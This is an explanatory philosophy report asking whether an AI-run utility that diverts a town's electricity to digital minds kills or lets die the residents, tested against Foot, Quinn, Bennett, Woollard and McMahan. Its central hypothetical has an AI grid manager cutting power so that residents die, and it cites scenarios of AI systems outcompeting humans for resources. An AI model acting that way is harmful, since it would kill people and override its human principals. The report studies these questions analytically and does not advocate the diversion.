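# Whether diverting resources from humans to digital minds is killing or letting die

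## The question and why the answer matters

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Philosophers and economists have begun to ask what would happen to people if very large numbers of digital minds needed the same electricity, land and materials that keep humans alive. The problem is sharpest in an AI-run economy, where AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions about production and supply. Such an economy might stop supplying humans and use the resources to run digital minds. If people died as a result, then on many moral views it would matter a good deal whether someone had killed them or let them die.

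Moral philosophers have mostly drawn the line between killing and letting die with small cases. A person who holds a swimmer's head under water kills him, while a person on the bank who could throw a rope, and doesn't, lets him drown. Cutting off a town's electricity to supply a data centre is somewhat like both. The operator acts, as the first person does, but the act takes away a form of help, which is what the person on the bank withholds. This report uses the word *diversion*, which does not prejudge the matter, for any change that gives digital minds resources that served humans or would have served them.

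### Digital minds and the competition for resources

The question assumes that digital minds have interests that matter morally, since otherwise they would gain no benefit to weigh against the human deaths. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, calls such minds largely hypothetical for now. He counts AI systems that show traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, without deciding whether they feel anything. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, give or take several orders of magnitude. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, using a definition that requires subjective experience. The median respondent thought it 90% likely that such minds are possible in principle and 50% likely that one will exist by 2050. Assuming the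 first arrives by 2040, the median forecast was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take digital minds seriously.

Large numbers of digital minds need not endanger humans. Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be the hard limit on their number, and he expects most of them, in the median case, to be companions, assistants and game characters, whose number depends on human demand. The danger arises if the number of digital minds no longer depends on human customers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an economy that looks rich while AI systems outcompete humans for land, energy and raw materials, until people cannot afford necessities. It might also become so specialised in serving AI that nobody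 maintains the infrastructure and supply chains humans need to survive. The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also observe that two parallel economies on a finite planet may come into conflict over energy, land and minerals.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, the best-known moral treatment of this conflict, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The idea goes back to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to it. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom argue that software could make such a creature real in several ways. A digital mind might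 run thousands of times faster than a brain and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Engineers might give it pleasures that never fade into boredom. Most simply, a digital mind would be cheap to support, because it needs no housing or transport, does not fall ill, and runs on hardware whose price has fallen for decades.

Shulman and Bostrom also list fast copying among the routes. A critic writing for the research group Arb Research fairly objects, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that a large population of digital minds would produce a lot of total well-being without being more efficient than humans at producing it. Copying matters instead because of its effect on wages. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if producers keep adding digital minds as long as doing so is profitable, wages could fall towards the cost of running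 a machine, which may be less than a human needs to survive.

Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter soon. Their median estimate was that such minds would account for 7.5% of all digital welfare ten years after the first digital mind. But the survey question covered only minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. Shulman and Bostrom's definition also includes a mind that has an ordinary human capacity for welfare but costs a hundredth as much as a human to keep going. The respondents' doubts don't apply to minds of this kind, which are enough to create the conflict.

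### What Shulman and Bostrom conclude

Suppose super-beneficiaries already exist. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish" once humans are no longer useful. They report this as an implication of the theory and do not recommend it. Many people will answer that some acts are wrong however much good they do. Deontological theories start from that thought and often treat giving away one's own possessions as going beyond duty and redistributing other people's as forbidden.

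Shulman and Bostrom argue that human interests may suffer even if nobody violates any deontological constraint, because digital minds could have stronger claims to state aid and scarce natural resources, which would shrink what humans can defensibly claim for themselves. Their example is a universal basic income. If digital minds have at least as good a claim to it as humans do, and copy themselves quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human can live on. If the state instead spends the money where it does the most good, it will buy a year of life for a digital mind before it buys a day for a human. In either case, humans would starve even though nobody had attacked or robbed them.

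The critic replies that fairness does not require equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others do not, and few think this is unfair discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept the principle that beings with the same moral status need not receive the same treatment. The reply answers the case for an equal stipend but does less to address the shortage, since a population that can copy itself without limit can make unlimited claims on the budget, whatever the payment per head. Shulman and Bostrom therefore discuss restrictions on copying.

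They prefer a compromise. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as the best option. They suggest it may be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much richer. The critic notes that they never explain how they reach the 90%. Presumably they think further wealth adds little once a person is very rich. In the 2023 paper they also suggest minimum shares, from enough for everyone to have a fantastically good life up to something like 10% of all accessible resources for present-day humanity, though they consider the case for the larger shares weaker.

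Diverting resources from humans to digital minds would break such a bargain. Shulman and Bostrom think the harder task is to keep it once digital minds outnumber humans and could do better by breaking it.

### The town case

In a simple example, an automated utility supplies 20 megawatts to a town of 10,000 people, who depend on that power for water, food and heat. The utility could use the power to run digital minds instead, but the residents have no other source and would die without it.

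Each resident's share is 2 kilowatts. To find out how many digital minds the same power could run, take an illustration from Shulman and Bostrom, who suppose that the energy needed to sustain one human for one month could sustain ten digital minds for one year. Ten minds for twelve months is 120 mind-months, so one resident's share of the power runs 120 digital minds, and the whole supply runs

10,000 × 120 = 1,200,000.

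Each of the 1.2 million minds would draw about 17 watts. The human brain runs on about 20, according to Shulman in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, so the ratio assumes hardware roughly as energy-efficient as a brain. This is only an assumption, and the critic is right that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds will need fewer resources to keep alive than people. Using their comparison of a digital year with a human day as the ratio instead would give 3.65 million minds. For the moral problem, it matters only that the number is far larger than 10,000.

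The case also shows that the 99.99% compromise is generous to humans only if the economy grows enormously. Applied to the town's own power station, it would leave the humans with 2 kilowatts, which is enough for one resident. The economy would need 200 gigawatts for 0.01% to keep the whole town alive. People who live on a fixed supply before that growth comes would need a guaranteed amount, because a percentage would not save them.

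### What depends on the label

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes alone, so the distinction between killing and letting die has no weight of its own for them. A total utilitarian would compare the well-being in the town's 10,000 human lives with the well-being in the 1.2 million digital ones. If a year of a digital mind's life is worth more than 1/120 of a human year, and nothing else is at stake, the utilitarian favours the diversion.

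Most other moral philosophers think the label matters, because killing needs a much stronger justification than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn held that, other things being equal, it takes far more to override a person's right not to be harmed by others than her right to be helped by them. Someone might think it permissible to let one person die to save five, but permissible to kill one only to save a thousand. (The figures are invented, but many people hold a view like this.) The town diversion would sustain 120 digital minds for each resident who dies, so this person must accept it if it counts as letting die but reject it if it counts as killing. A large benefit to digital minds might therefore excuse letting humans die without excusing killing them.

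The example treats the 1.2 million as minds that already exist and will end without the power, but they might instead be minds that nobody has yet created. Some philosophers hold, in Jan Narveson's phrase, that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version of that view, creating new minds benefits no one, so there would be little to excuse diverting the power from humans, even if that only counted as letting them die. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would reject the strict version, since it also implies that we have no reason to protect future generations from climate change, though they allow that existing people might count for somewhat more.

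In a well-known argument, James Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. He described two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Quinn replied that killing and letting die can be equally bad when neither is justified, even if letting die is easier to justify. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than her right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's. Quinn's reply seems to deserve more weight in the town case than Rachels's argument, because the diversion has a justification, the 1.2 million digital lives, and the dispute is over whether it is enough.

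Even so, classifying an act as killing or letting die doesn't settle whether it is wrong. A parent who lets a child die by not feeding it does something gravely wrong, while someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may have done nothing wrong. Many people also think it is sometimes permissible to kill an innocent person. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's version of the trolley problem, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. Most people think he may do so, though Thomson later decided that he may not. So the utility could be acting wrongly even if it would only let the residents die, particularly if it owed them the power, and showing that it would kill them would not quite prove that it was acting wrongly.

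The town case lacks the detail needed to classify it with confidence as killing or letting die. It doesn't specify who owns the power plant, who runs it, whether it needs constant upkeep, or whether the residents lose power because someone flips a switch, neglects the plant for years or offers a higher price. The rival accounts of killing and letting die depend on such details, and some give more weight to whether the residents have a right to the supply. We can change one feature at a time while keeping the deaths and the digital minds the same. If our judgement then shifts, the changed feature is the likely reason. However, Shelly Kagan objected to Rachels that a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still make a difference in another, and that objection applies to this method too.

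## How philosophers separate doing harm from allowing it

Before we can classify the town case under any account of killing and letting die, we have to fill in some missing details. Suppose the utility owns the power plant, and the electricity reaches the town without anyone having to do anything further. One night the AI system that manages the supply sends a single command that opens a breaker on the town's line. The 20 megawatts go to a data centre, and over the next few days the residents die of cold and thirst. The AI system foresees their deaths but does not intend them.

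Philosophers developed their tests using cases about boulders, runaway trams and drowning swimmers, so anyone who applies a test to the power grid is extending it to a case its author never discussed. They are also assuming that an AI manager is the kind of thing that can kill or let die, which some people would dispute.

The manager may have killed people without aiming at their deaths. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with gravediggers who sell the same oil because they need more graves to dig. Only the gravediggers aim at anyone's death, but she counts the merchants as murderers too. We also can't separate killing from letting die just by asking whether the manager did something. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance, rather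 than merely allowing it to go badly.

### Foot's fatal sequences

Foot (1984), in *Killing and Letting Die*, starts from the way a coroner identifies one sequence of events as the fatal one, and asks how the agent is related to that sequence. An agent does harm by starting the sequence, or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. An agent allows harm by not stopping a sequence he could have stopped. Foot also counts it as allowing when someone removes an obstacle that was holding a harm back, as a person who pulls out a plug allows the water to flow.

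Philippa Foot illustrates the difference between doing and allowing harm with a jeep driver who is hurrying to save five people from the tide. If he hears of one more person in danger elsewhere, he may drive on and leave that person to die. But if a man is trapped on the narrow road ahead, in danger only from the jeep, the driver may not run him over to reach the five. In both cases, driving on would save five people and one would die, but only in the second would the driver start the sequence of events that kills someone.

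A coroner would record the residents' cause of death as hypothermia or dehydration. The manager did not create the cold or thirst, but the command removed the electricity that was holding them back. It therefore looks like a case of enabling, in which the manager lets the residents die. Foot writes of a very similar case that turning off a respirator might be called killing, although it seems "morally indistinguishable from allowing ...". The verdict would change if the data centre gave off fumes that poisoned the town. In one of Foot's examples, a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. That would start a new fatal sequence, and she thinks the hospital is not permitted to make the gas.

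If the switch only allows the deaths, Foot's other views could make the switch hard to object to. Her 1967 article describes a patient who needs a massive dose of a scarce drug. Five more patients arrive, each of whom needs a fifth of that dose. She thinks we would feel bound to let the first patient die and save the five. In the town, each resident's share of the power runs 120 digital minds. If those minds already exist and will end without it, Foot's reasoning about the drug suggests that the manager should make the switch, not just that it may. Elizabeth Anscombe disagreed with Foot about the drug in a short reply printed after the article. She argued that as long as someone who needed the drug got it, none of the others could say it was owed to them, so a doctor who gave it all to the first patient would wrong nobody. By the same reasoning, a manager that kept supplying the town would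 wrong none of the digital minds. Foot's own view also leaves room to object to the switch, because she thinks a man can murder his child or his aged relatives by letting them starve. A utility with a strict duty to supply the town might likewise commit murder by letting the residents die.

A passage in Foot's later essay points the other way. She argues that a fetus depends on its mother, as children depend on their parents for food, but is not in jeopardy merely by being in her womb, so abortion originates a fatal sequence. Residents with a reliable supply also seem to be dependent rather than in jeopardy. If that is enough for diverting the supply to count as originating a fatal sequence, the manager kills them.

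Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, thinks Foot was wrong here to look for a threat that existed beforehand. Someone who drives past a man trapped on a hillside lets him die even if the boulder that crushes him starts to roll several hours later. On Woollard's reading, what matters is whether the fatal sequence is independent of the agent in the right way, and she grants that Foot's account is incomplete until someone says what the right way is. A follower of Foot is therefore more likely to classify the switch as letting die than as killing, but that verdict is not secure.

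### Quinn's most direct contribution

Warren Quinn defended a simpler test in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). An agent does harm if his most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if his most direct contribution is an inaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one contribution is more direct than another if the second helps to explain the harm only by explaining the first. Foot's jeep driver acts when he speeds past the person he cannot help, but his driving explains the death only by explaining why he didn't stop. His most direct contribution is therefore the failure to stop.

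The residents lost power because the manager sent the command. That command, rather than any later failure to help, is the manager's most direct contribution to the loss, so on Quinn's test the manager kills them.

Cases in which someone withdraws his own help are a problem for Quinn's test. Jeff McMahan imagines a man who will be disfigured unless he has an expensive operation. The man seizes a rich person's wallet, but the owner chases him and gets it back. Woollard (2013) observes in *If This Is My Body* that the owner has acted, yet seems only to have refused to pay for the operation. Quinn suspected that his test might need "special amendments" for active withdrawals of aid, but Woollard notes that he never explained what they were.

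He also said little about what makes something an action. Jonathan Bennett objected that his test works only if we already know which things are actions. Someone who pushes a boulder, for example, also fails to leave it where it is. The objection can seem pedantic when applied to people, because we can usually see whether pushing the boulder or leaving it alone involves exertion. It is more serious for software, where the same line of code might equally be described as sending power to the data centre or as no longer sending it to the town.

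### Tests that count or compare alternatives

In *Negation and Abstention*, Bennett (1993) tries to draw the line between doing and allowing harm without relying on the word "action". He describes a vehicle that rolls off a cliff. In one case the agent pushes it, and in the other it is already rolling and he fails to put a rock in its way. Bennett explains each crash by combining the facts about the surroundings with the least informative fact about the agent that will complete the explanation. In the first case we need the fact that the agent pushed the vehicle, while in the second it is enough that he didn't move the rock, and what he did instead makes no difference.

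Bennett calls the fact that the agent pushed positive, because few of the ways he could have moved would have made it true. He calls the fact that the agent did not move the rock negative, because nearly all of them would have. In effect the test looks at a fraction:

behaviour open to the agent that leads to the harm ÷ all the behaviour open to the agent.

Bennett counts an agent as doing harm, or being "positively relevant" to it, if only a small fraction of the ways he could have moved would have led to it. If a large fraction would have, the agent is "negatively relevant" and only allows the harm. Because there are infinitely many ways to move, Bennett can't find the fraction by counting, so he assigns equal shares of the possible movements to equally specific descriptions.

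Nearly everything the manager could have sent that night would have left the breaker closed, so by this test the manager does harm. Bennett says the same about a closer parallel, in which the agent kicks away a rock that would have stopped the vehicle. He thinks the agent obviously makes the crash happen, even though we can also say that the agent "allows" the vehicle to roll on.

Bennett defined his test for bodily movements, but the manager has no body. If we count commands instead, the answer depends on how the control panel is designed. Suppose the manager must send power either to the town or to one of 100 data centres, and these 101 options are equally specific. Then 100 of the 101 choices kill the residents, so the manager merely allows their deaths. Now suppose the control panel lists one data centre and 100 routes for sending power to the town. Only 1 of the 101 choices is fatal,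 so the same decision to power a data centre counts as doing harm.

In *Most Ways I could Move*, Woollard (2011) mentions a similar problem with an almost paralysed man. He can leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down, and either press calls the nurse. Two of his three possible movements call her, so Bennett's test seems to class his calling her as an omission. Woollard thinks we can avoid this result by considering what makes a movement possible. That seems less likely to help with the menu, since the manager could clearly have chosen any item on it.

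Quinn attacked Bennett's test with two cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia. In the first, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would save Bill, so on Bennett's test Henry does harm by sitting still. In the second, a motion detector will set off the bomb if Henry moves. Almost anything he could do would kill Bill, so on the test he only allows the death if he waves an arm. Both verdicts seem backwards. It also seems permissible for Henry to sit still in the first case if that is necessary to save five other people, but not to set off the motion detector to save them.

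Bennett stood by his verdicts. He replied that staying out of a sequence of events usually takes no special behaviour, so we carelessly treat stillness as always a way of allowing. If Henry wanted the explosion and had to sweat and strain to keep still, Bennett argued, we would be readier to say that he made it happen. Bennett also gave an example in which someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates that person by not moving. The example shows that a person can do harm by staying still, but it gives little support to Bennett's verdict about the dust, because the sitter's own weight is crushing the victim, while nothing of Henry's is doing anything to Bill.

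Other tests compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent. Shelly Kagan considered asking whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. In the town, the verdict would then depend on who else would have run the plant, which is a strange thing for it to depend on. If another system would have run it and kept the town supplied, the manager counts as doing harm. If nobody would have run it, the residents would have had no supply to lose, and the manager counts as merely allowing their deaths.

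Kagan supplied the standard counterexample to this test while arguing that the tempting ways of drawing the distinction all fail. A king's younger brother squanders his inheritance and begs the king for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. Without the king, the prince would have inherited the throne and eaten well, so by the test the king did harm, though he clearly only let his brother die. Another test is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had merely been absent. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Frances Howard-Snyder objects with the example of an SS officer, Franz, who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time, so by this test Franz did no harm, though he killed the victim.

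In her best-known example, an assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, watches from across the street, ready to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor only by turning his gun on Baxter. Most of the things Sassan could do would therefore leave Victor dead, so Bennett's test implies that he merely allows Victor's death, even though he shot him. Bennett replied that the harm to explain is Victor's death at that particular moment, since Baxter would have killed him slightly later. But we can easily change the example so that Baxter's bullet would have arrived at exactly the same time.

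Woollard traces the problem to an assumption behind all these tests: that an agent who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it happens. If Baxter stood behind a bulletproof shield, Sassan could not have saved Victor, but he would still have killed Victor by shooting him.

This matters more for AI systems than for assassins, because software is easy to duplicate. A utility could run a standby copy of the manager that would send the same command if the original hesitated. The original's command would then make no difference to whether the residents died, so a test based only on that difference would imply that the original did not kill them. Quinn's test handles Sassan's case better, because pulling the trigger is an action even if someone else is waiting to shoot. Woollard suggests using the comparisons only to tell actions from inactions. If Sassan had not existed, it would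 be false that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it was an action. If he had only failed to stop Baxter, it would still be true in a world without him that he did not stop Baxter, so the failure would be an inaction. By this standard, the copy that sent the command acted, even if other copies were ready to send it.

### Woollard's chain of facts

Woollard's account develops Foot's idea of a sequence. In her 2013 paper, Bob has been bitten by a snake and must get to hospital quickly. If he pushes a boulder out of his way and it rolls onto someone else, Victor, he does harm. If the boulder is already rolling towards Victor and Bob declines to park his car in front of it, he allows harm. In two further cases, a car is already standing in the boulder's path and Bob drives it away to get to hospital. Woollard classes this as allowing harm if the car is Bob's and as doing harm if it is Victor's.

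To explain this she separates *substantial* facts, which can be links in a chain of events, from non-substantial ones, which normally form only the background. For example, it is a substantial fact that a boulder is rolling, but a non-substantial fact that no wall stands in its way. On her account, someone does harm exactly when a fact about how he behaved is a link in the harmful sequence. His behaviour is not part of the sequence if it matters only because of a background fact. We can check this by supposing that the background fact made no difference. If the boulder were too big for any car to stop, it would not matter that Bob had driven away. His driving therefore matters only because the car is missing, which is normally a background fact.

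An exception applies when the missing barrier belonged to the victim. The absence of Victor's own car then counts as part of the sequence that kills him, just as the absence of a skydiver's parachute does if someone removes it before the jump. Woollard calls such a fact substantial relative to that harm. She uses this condition in place of McMahan's tests of who provided the protection and whether it still needed anything from that person.

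If the residents had batteries that could keep them alive without the utility's power, the manager's command would be harmless. The command therefore leads to their deaths only because the power is missing. Since the utility owns the power, its absence is background, and the manager lets the residents die. If the power belonged to the residents, the manager would kill them with the same command. Belonging, in Woollard's sense, does not require legal title, so a car that Bob has rented or borrowed also counts as his.

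Woollard argues that whether someone did harm or allowed it can depend on who owned what, though this may seem odd for a question about what someone did. She says our judgements change with ownership, as in the two cases of the parked car, and that they should, because doing harm is fundamentally a way of intruding on what belongs to someone else.

Guns are a harder problem for Woollard's account. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out that in most guns, pulling the trigger removes a barrier by disconnecting the sear, a catch that holds back a spring. The sear belongs to the gunman, so Woollard's account seems to imply that he merely allows his victim to die. Woollard replies that the sear is more than a barrier, because without it the spring would have had no tension and there would have been no threat. The gunman therefore uses the sear to do harm, and she amends her account to cover resources that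 are themselves part of the threat. The amendment might apply to some utilities. If the power plant had poisoned the town's wells, and its electricity ran the filters that made the water drinkable, the owner could hardly say that switching off the filters was just withdrawing a gift.

### Why the distinction should matter

Like Quinn, Foot bases the distinction on the claim that rights against interference are stronger than rights to goods or services. A critic can ask why rights against interference should be stronger.

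Quinn's answer begins with what it means for a person's body to be his. Suppose others may injure or kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose. Then even when they may not kill him, it is only because his loss would be at least as great as their gain, and his own say makes no difference. His body then "seems rather to belong to the human community", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes him. It is his only if his say over what happens to it can override the greater needs of others.

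The argument is especially relevant to super-beneficiaries, beings who could nearly always gain more from a resource than a human would lose without it. Among humans with roughly equal needs, a rule that let people kill for the greater total benefit would still spare most people most of the time. If super-beneficiaries existed, the same rule would hardly protect humans.

Howard-Snyder called Quinn's argument "a funny sort of defense of negative rights". Quinn may have shown that a person needs some rights that do not give way to the general good, but many other sets of rights would meet that need. For example, we could put rights over the upper half of the body ahead of rights over the lower half. That would be arbitrary, but she thought Quinn's argument does no better at identifying a special feature of the right not to be harmed by others.

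Woollard tries to supply that feature with the idea of imposition, which she takes from Frances Kamm. A driver who hits a pedestrian imposes on her physically, because a chain of substantial facts leads from his driving to her body. Woollard calls this *causal imposition*. If morality required a driver to wreck his car to save a pedestrian from some other danger, the pedestrian's needs would impose on him. This is *normative imposition*, a requirement to put one's body or belongings at someone else's service.

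Woollard argues that for something to belong to a person, he needs protection from both causal and normative imposition. A car is not mine if others may take it apart whenever they need the parts, or if I must lend it out whenever that would do some good. A rule against doing harm protects against causal imposition, and a permission to allow harm protects against normative imposition. A rule about the halves of the body protects against neither. We also could not protect people as strongly against harm that others allow as against harm that others do, because people would then have to use their own bodies to protect other people's, and their bodies would no longer be theirs.

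This seems a good answer to Howard-Snyder, though it works only for someone who accepts that things belong to people in this strong sense. Woollard acknowledges this and thinks our bodies are the clearest example. A total utilitarian can reply that not even our bodies belong to us in this way. Bennett's account offers no comparable defence, and most readers take it to imply that doing harm is in itself no worse than allowing it. The morality of a death doesn't seem to depend on how many other ways of behaving would have led to it. Woollard disagrees, because requiring us to do something specific restricts our freedom to use what is ours much more than requiring us to avoid one specific thing.

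In the town, Woollard's argument protects both the residents' bodies and the power plant's owner from having to run it for them. Neither protection is absolute. She thinks we must sacrifice a lot to save people in an immediate emergency, though less to relieve continuing poverty. A town that will freeze this week looks like an emergency, so the utility might have to keep the power on even if cutting it off would only be letting people die.

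How the argument applies to the AI manager is less clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kamm has suggested that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to machines without experiences. If the manager has no experiences and owns nothing, it has no life or property for the residents' needs to intrude on. Any permission to let them die would then have to come from the interests of whoever owns the power.

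### Why the accounts disagree about the switch

Quinn and Bennett ask what the manager contributed to the deaths, and both answer that he gave a command. Foot asks what the residents died of, and her answer is cold and thirst, which the electricity had been preventing. Woollard agrees with Foot so far but also asks whose electricity it was. The table below changes one detail of the case at a time. The row for Kagan's test assumes that a different manager would have kept supplying the town, except where a standby was ready to send the same command.

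| Account | One command cuts off the utility's power | The manager allots the power afresh every hour | A standby would have sent the same command | The residents own the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foot | Probably allowing | Probably allowing | Probably allowing | Allowing on the usual reading, doing on Woollard's |
| Quinn | Doing | Allowing | Doing | Doing |
| Bennett | Doing | Allowing, if most possible allotments leave the town out | Allowing | Doing |
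| Kagan's test | Doing | Doing | Allowing | Doing |
| Woollard | Allowing | Allowing | Allowing | Doing |

The hourly allotment changes Quinn's verdict because the town now gets power only if the manager assigns it. The manager still acts when it writes "data centre" for the next hour, but this act explains the deaths only by explaining why it assigned the town nothing. The manager is like Foot's jeep driver as he speeds past the person he cannot help.

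Woollard thinks you may take your own life preserver out of a drowning man's reach to save your own life or five other people's, but not to save one other person or to protect your savings. She thinks that moving it probably only allows him to drown, but that it is harder to justify than not throwing it to him in the first place. So even if the manager's act was not a killing, it may matter that the manager had to act, and cutting off a town could need a better reason than declining to connect it.

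But Quinn's test makes the answer depend too much on how the control software works. If a utility replaced a standing connection with an hourly schedule, nothing would change for the people who need the power to live. Yet a decision to stop supplying them would now count as letting them die, when before it would have counted as killing them. Foot rejected the same distinction for respirators, writing that a machine someone had to turn on again each morning would raise the same moral problems as one that runs until someone turns it off.

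## Withdrawing aid and removing protection

Philosophers call anything that keeps a harm from reaching someone a *barrier*. A respirator that keeps a patient alive is a barrier, and so is the town's electricity, which protects people from cold and thirst. Accounts of killing and letting die mostly agree that pushing a boulder onto someone is killing and that failing to stop one is letting die. Removing a barrier is harder to classify, because the person who removes it acts, as the pusher does, but sets nothing in motion that reaches the victim. If someone turns off another person's respirator, for example, the patient dies of the illness that the machine was holding back.

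### McMahan's cases and his rule

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, compares pairs of cases in which two people remove the same barrier but only one of them seems to kill. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* retells the best-known pair. A person jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter has set up a self-standing net below. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away while the firefighter's back is turned. In the other, the firefighter moves it to the foot of another building, where it will catch two people. McMahan thinks the enemy kills the jumper, while the firefighter lets him die. Likewise, he thinks an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and switches off a respirator kills the patient, while a doctor who switches it off with official approval lets the patient die.

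In a third example, which McMahan calls Impoverished Village, a man has given his accountant full power of attorney. He learns that the accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to give away 10% of the man's income to save the lives of people in a remote village. He phones and tells the accountant not to. The call is an action, and people die because of it, but making it seems no worse than not giving in the first place.

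McMahan's rule for sorting these cases has three parts. Removing a barrier merely allows harm if

the remover provided the barrier, **and** the barrier is either not self-sustaining **or** not yet operative.

In every other case, removing a barrier does harm. A barrier is self-sustaining if it keeps protecting someone without further contributions from the provider, and operative if it is already protecting that person. The idea is that someone who is still helping may stop, but a person who is already safe without more help loses something when the protection is removed.

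The enemy fails the rule because he provided nothing. The man on the phone passes because his money has not yet reached the village. The firefighter's net stands up by itself, so he presumably passes because it has not yet caught anyone. The respirator is already keeping the patient alive, so the doctor passes only if the respirator is not self-sustaining. The doctor did not personally provide the respirator, but McMahan allows one person to act on another's behalf, or several to act as a team.

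Frances Kamm offers a reason why such cases might be easier to justify than ordinary killings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a person who is let die loses only life he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and that he has a weaker claim to that life than to what he has independently of the agent. She adds that some killings share these features and are then no worse than letting die. Someone who accepts her reason can therefore worry less about whether a case counts as killing or letting die.

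### The rule applied to the town

McMahan's rule extends easily to a power grid, though he did not discuss that case. The utility owns the plant and the manager sends the command on its behalf, so the manager is in the position of the doctor with official approval. If an outside system broke into the controls and sent the same command, it would be in the enemy's position and would kill the residents. In an AI-run economy, it may be much harder to identify the provider.

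The power is already running the town's pumps and heaters, so it is operative. The manager therefore can't use the excuse that the man on the phone had. The manager could use that excuse in a new district that the utility had wired up but not yet connected.

The verdict now depends on whether the supply is self-sustaining in McMahan's sense. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005), a critique in the journal *Philosophical Books*, points out that for him, even aid that needs no further action is not self-sustaining if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". A life-support machine draws on the provider's resources all the time and has an opportunity cost, meaning that the provider gives up whatever else those resources could do. The town's supply has one too, since the power could run digital minds instead. So although electricity reaches the town without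 further action, the supply is not self-sustaining, and McMahan's rule implies that the manager lets the residents die.

On this reading, a barrier stops counting as self-sustaining as soon as its owner has another use for it. Super-beneficiaries could use almost any land, metal or power, so in an economy that included them, hardly anything would be self-sustaining until the provider had given it away for good. Only what already belonged to the residents would be protected, such as the water in their tanks, and the utility would be killing them if it pumped that water back out.

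McMahan's 1993 article adds that the provider must not have caused the victim's need for help. McMahan later clarified that cutting someone off is, in itself, only letting him die, even if the provider created his need. But it may complete an earlier killing. A man who infects someone, keeps him alive and then disconnects him has killed him by infecting him. Likewise, if the utility had scrapped the town's old generators to win its customers and then cut the power, it would have killed the residents by scrapping the generators, and cutting the power would only have let them die.

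### Whether withdrawing one's own aid causes death

The *Philosophical Books* critique rejects the verdict that the provider lets the victim die. It holds that, roughly, you let something happen when it will happen unless someone makes a change, you know you could make that change, and you decide not to. The outcome would have been the same if you had made no decision at all. If the manager had made no decision that night, the breaker would have stayed closed and the residents would have lived. On this definition, the manager therefore caused their deaths, whoever owned the power.

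The article then distinguishes causing a death from killing. A person is killed by whatever we would single out as the cause of death, so when a doctor removes a patient's respirator, the illness kills the patient, and cold would kill the residents. A withdrawal is a killing only if it produces a new cause of death. In the article's example, a patient's body has adapted so thoroughly to a drug that when the machine supplying it stops, he dies of shock, not of his disease.

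The critique's most serious charge is that McMahan's rule is circular. McMahan wanted to distinguish killing from letting die without relying on which is easier to justify. He warns against calling a mother who lets her baby starve a killer just because what she does is wrong. According to the critique, he makes the opposite mistake with providers. Someone may rightly use resources that "properly belong" to him, so the rule seems to count a withdrawal as letting die because it is permissible. If so, the utility can't use its ownership of the power to show that the diversion is only letting die, and then defend the diversion on that ground, because the second step would add nothing to the claim of ownership.

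This seems right, but it doesn't show that ownership is irrelevant. Woollard openly builds ownership into her account and argues that it should be there. A defender of McMahan could do the same, but would have to give up the neutral test that McMahan wanted.

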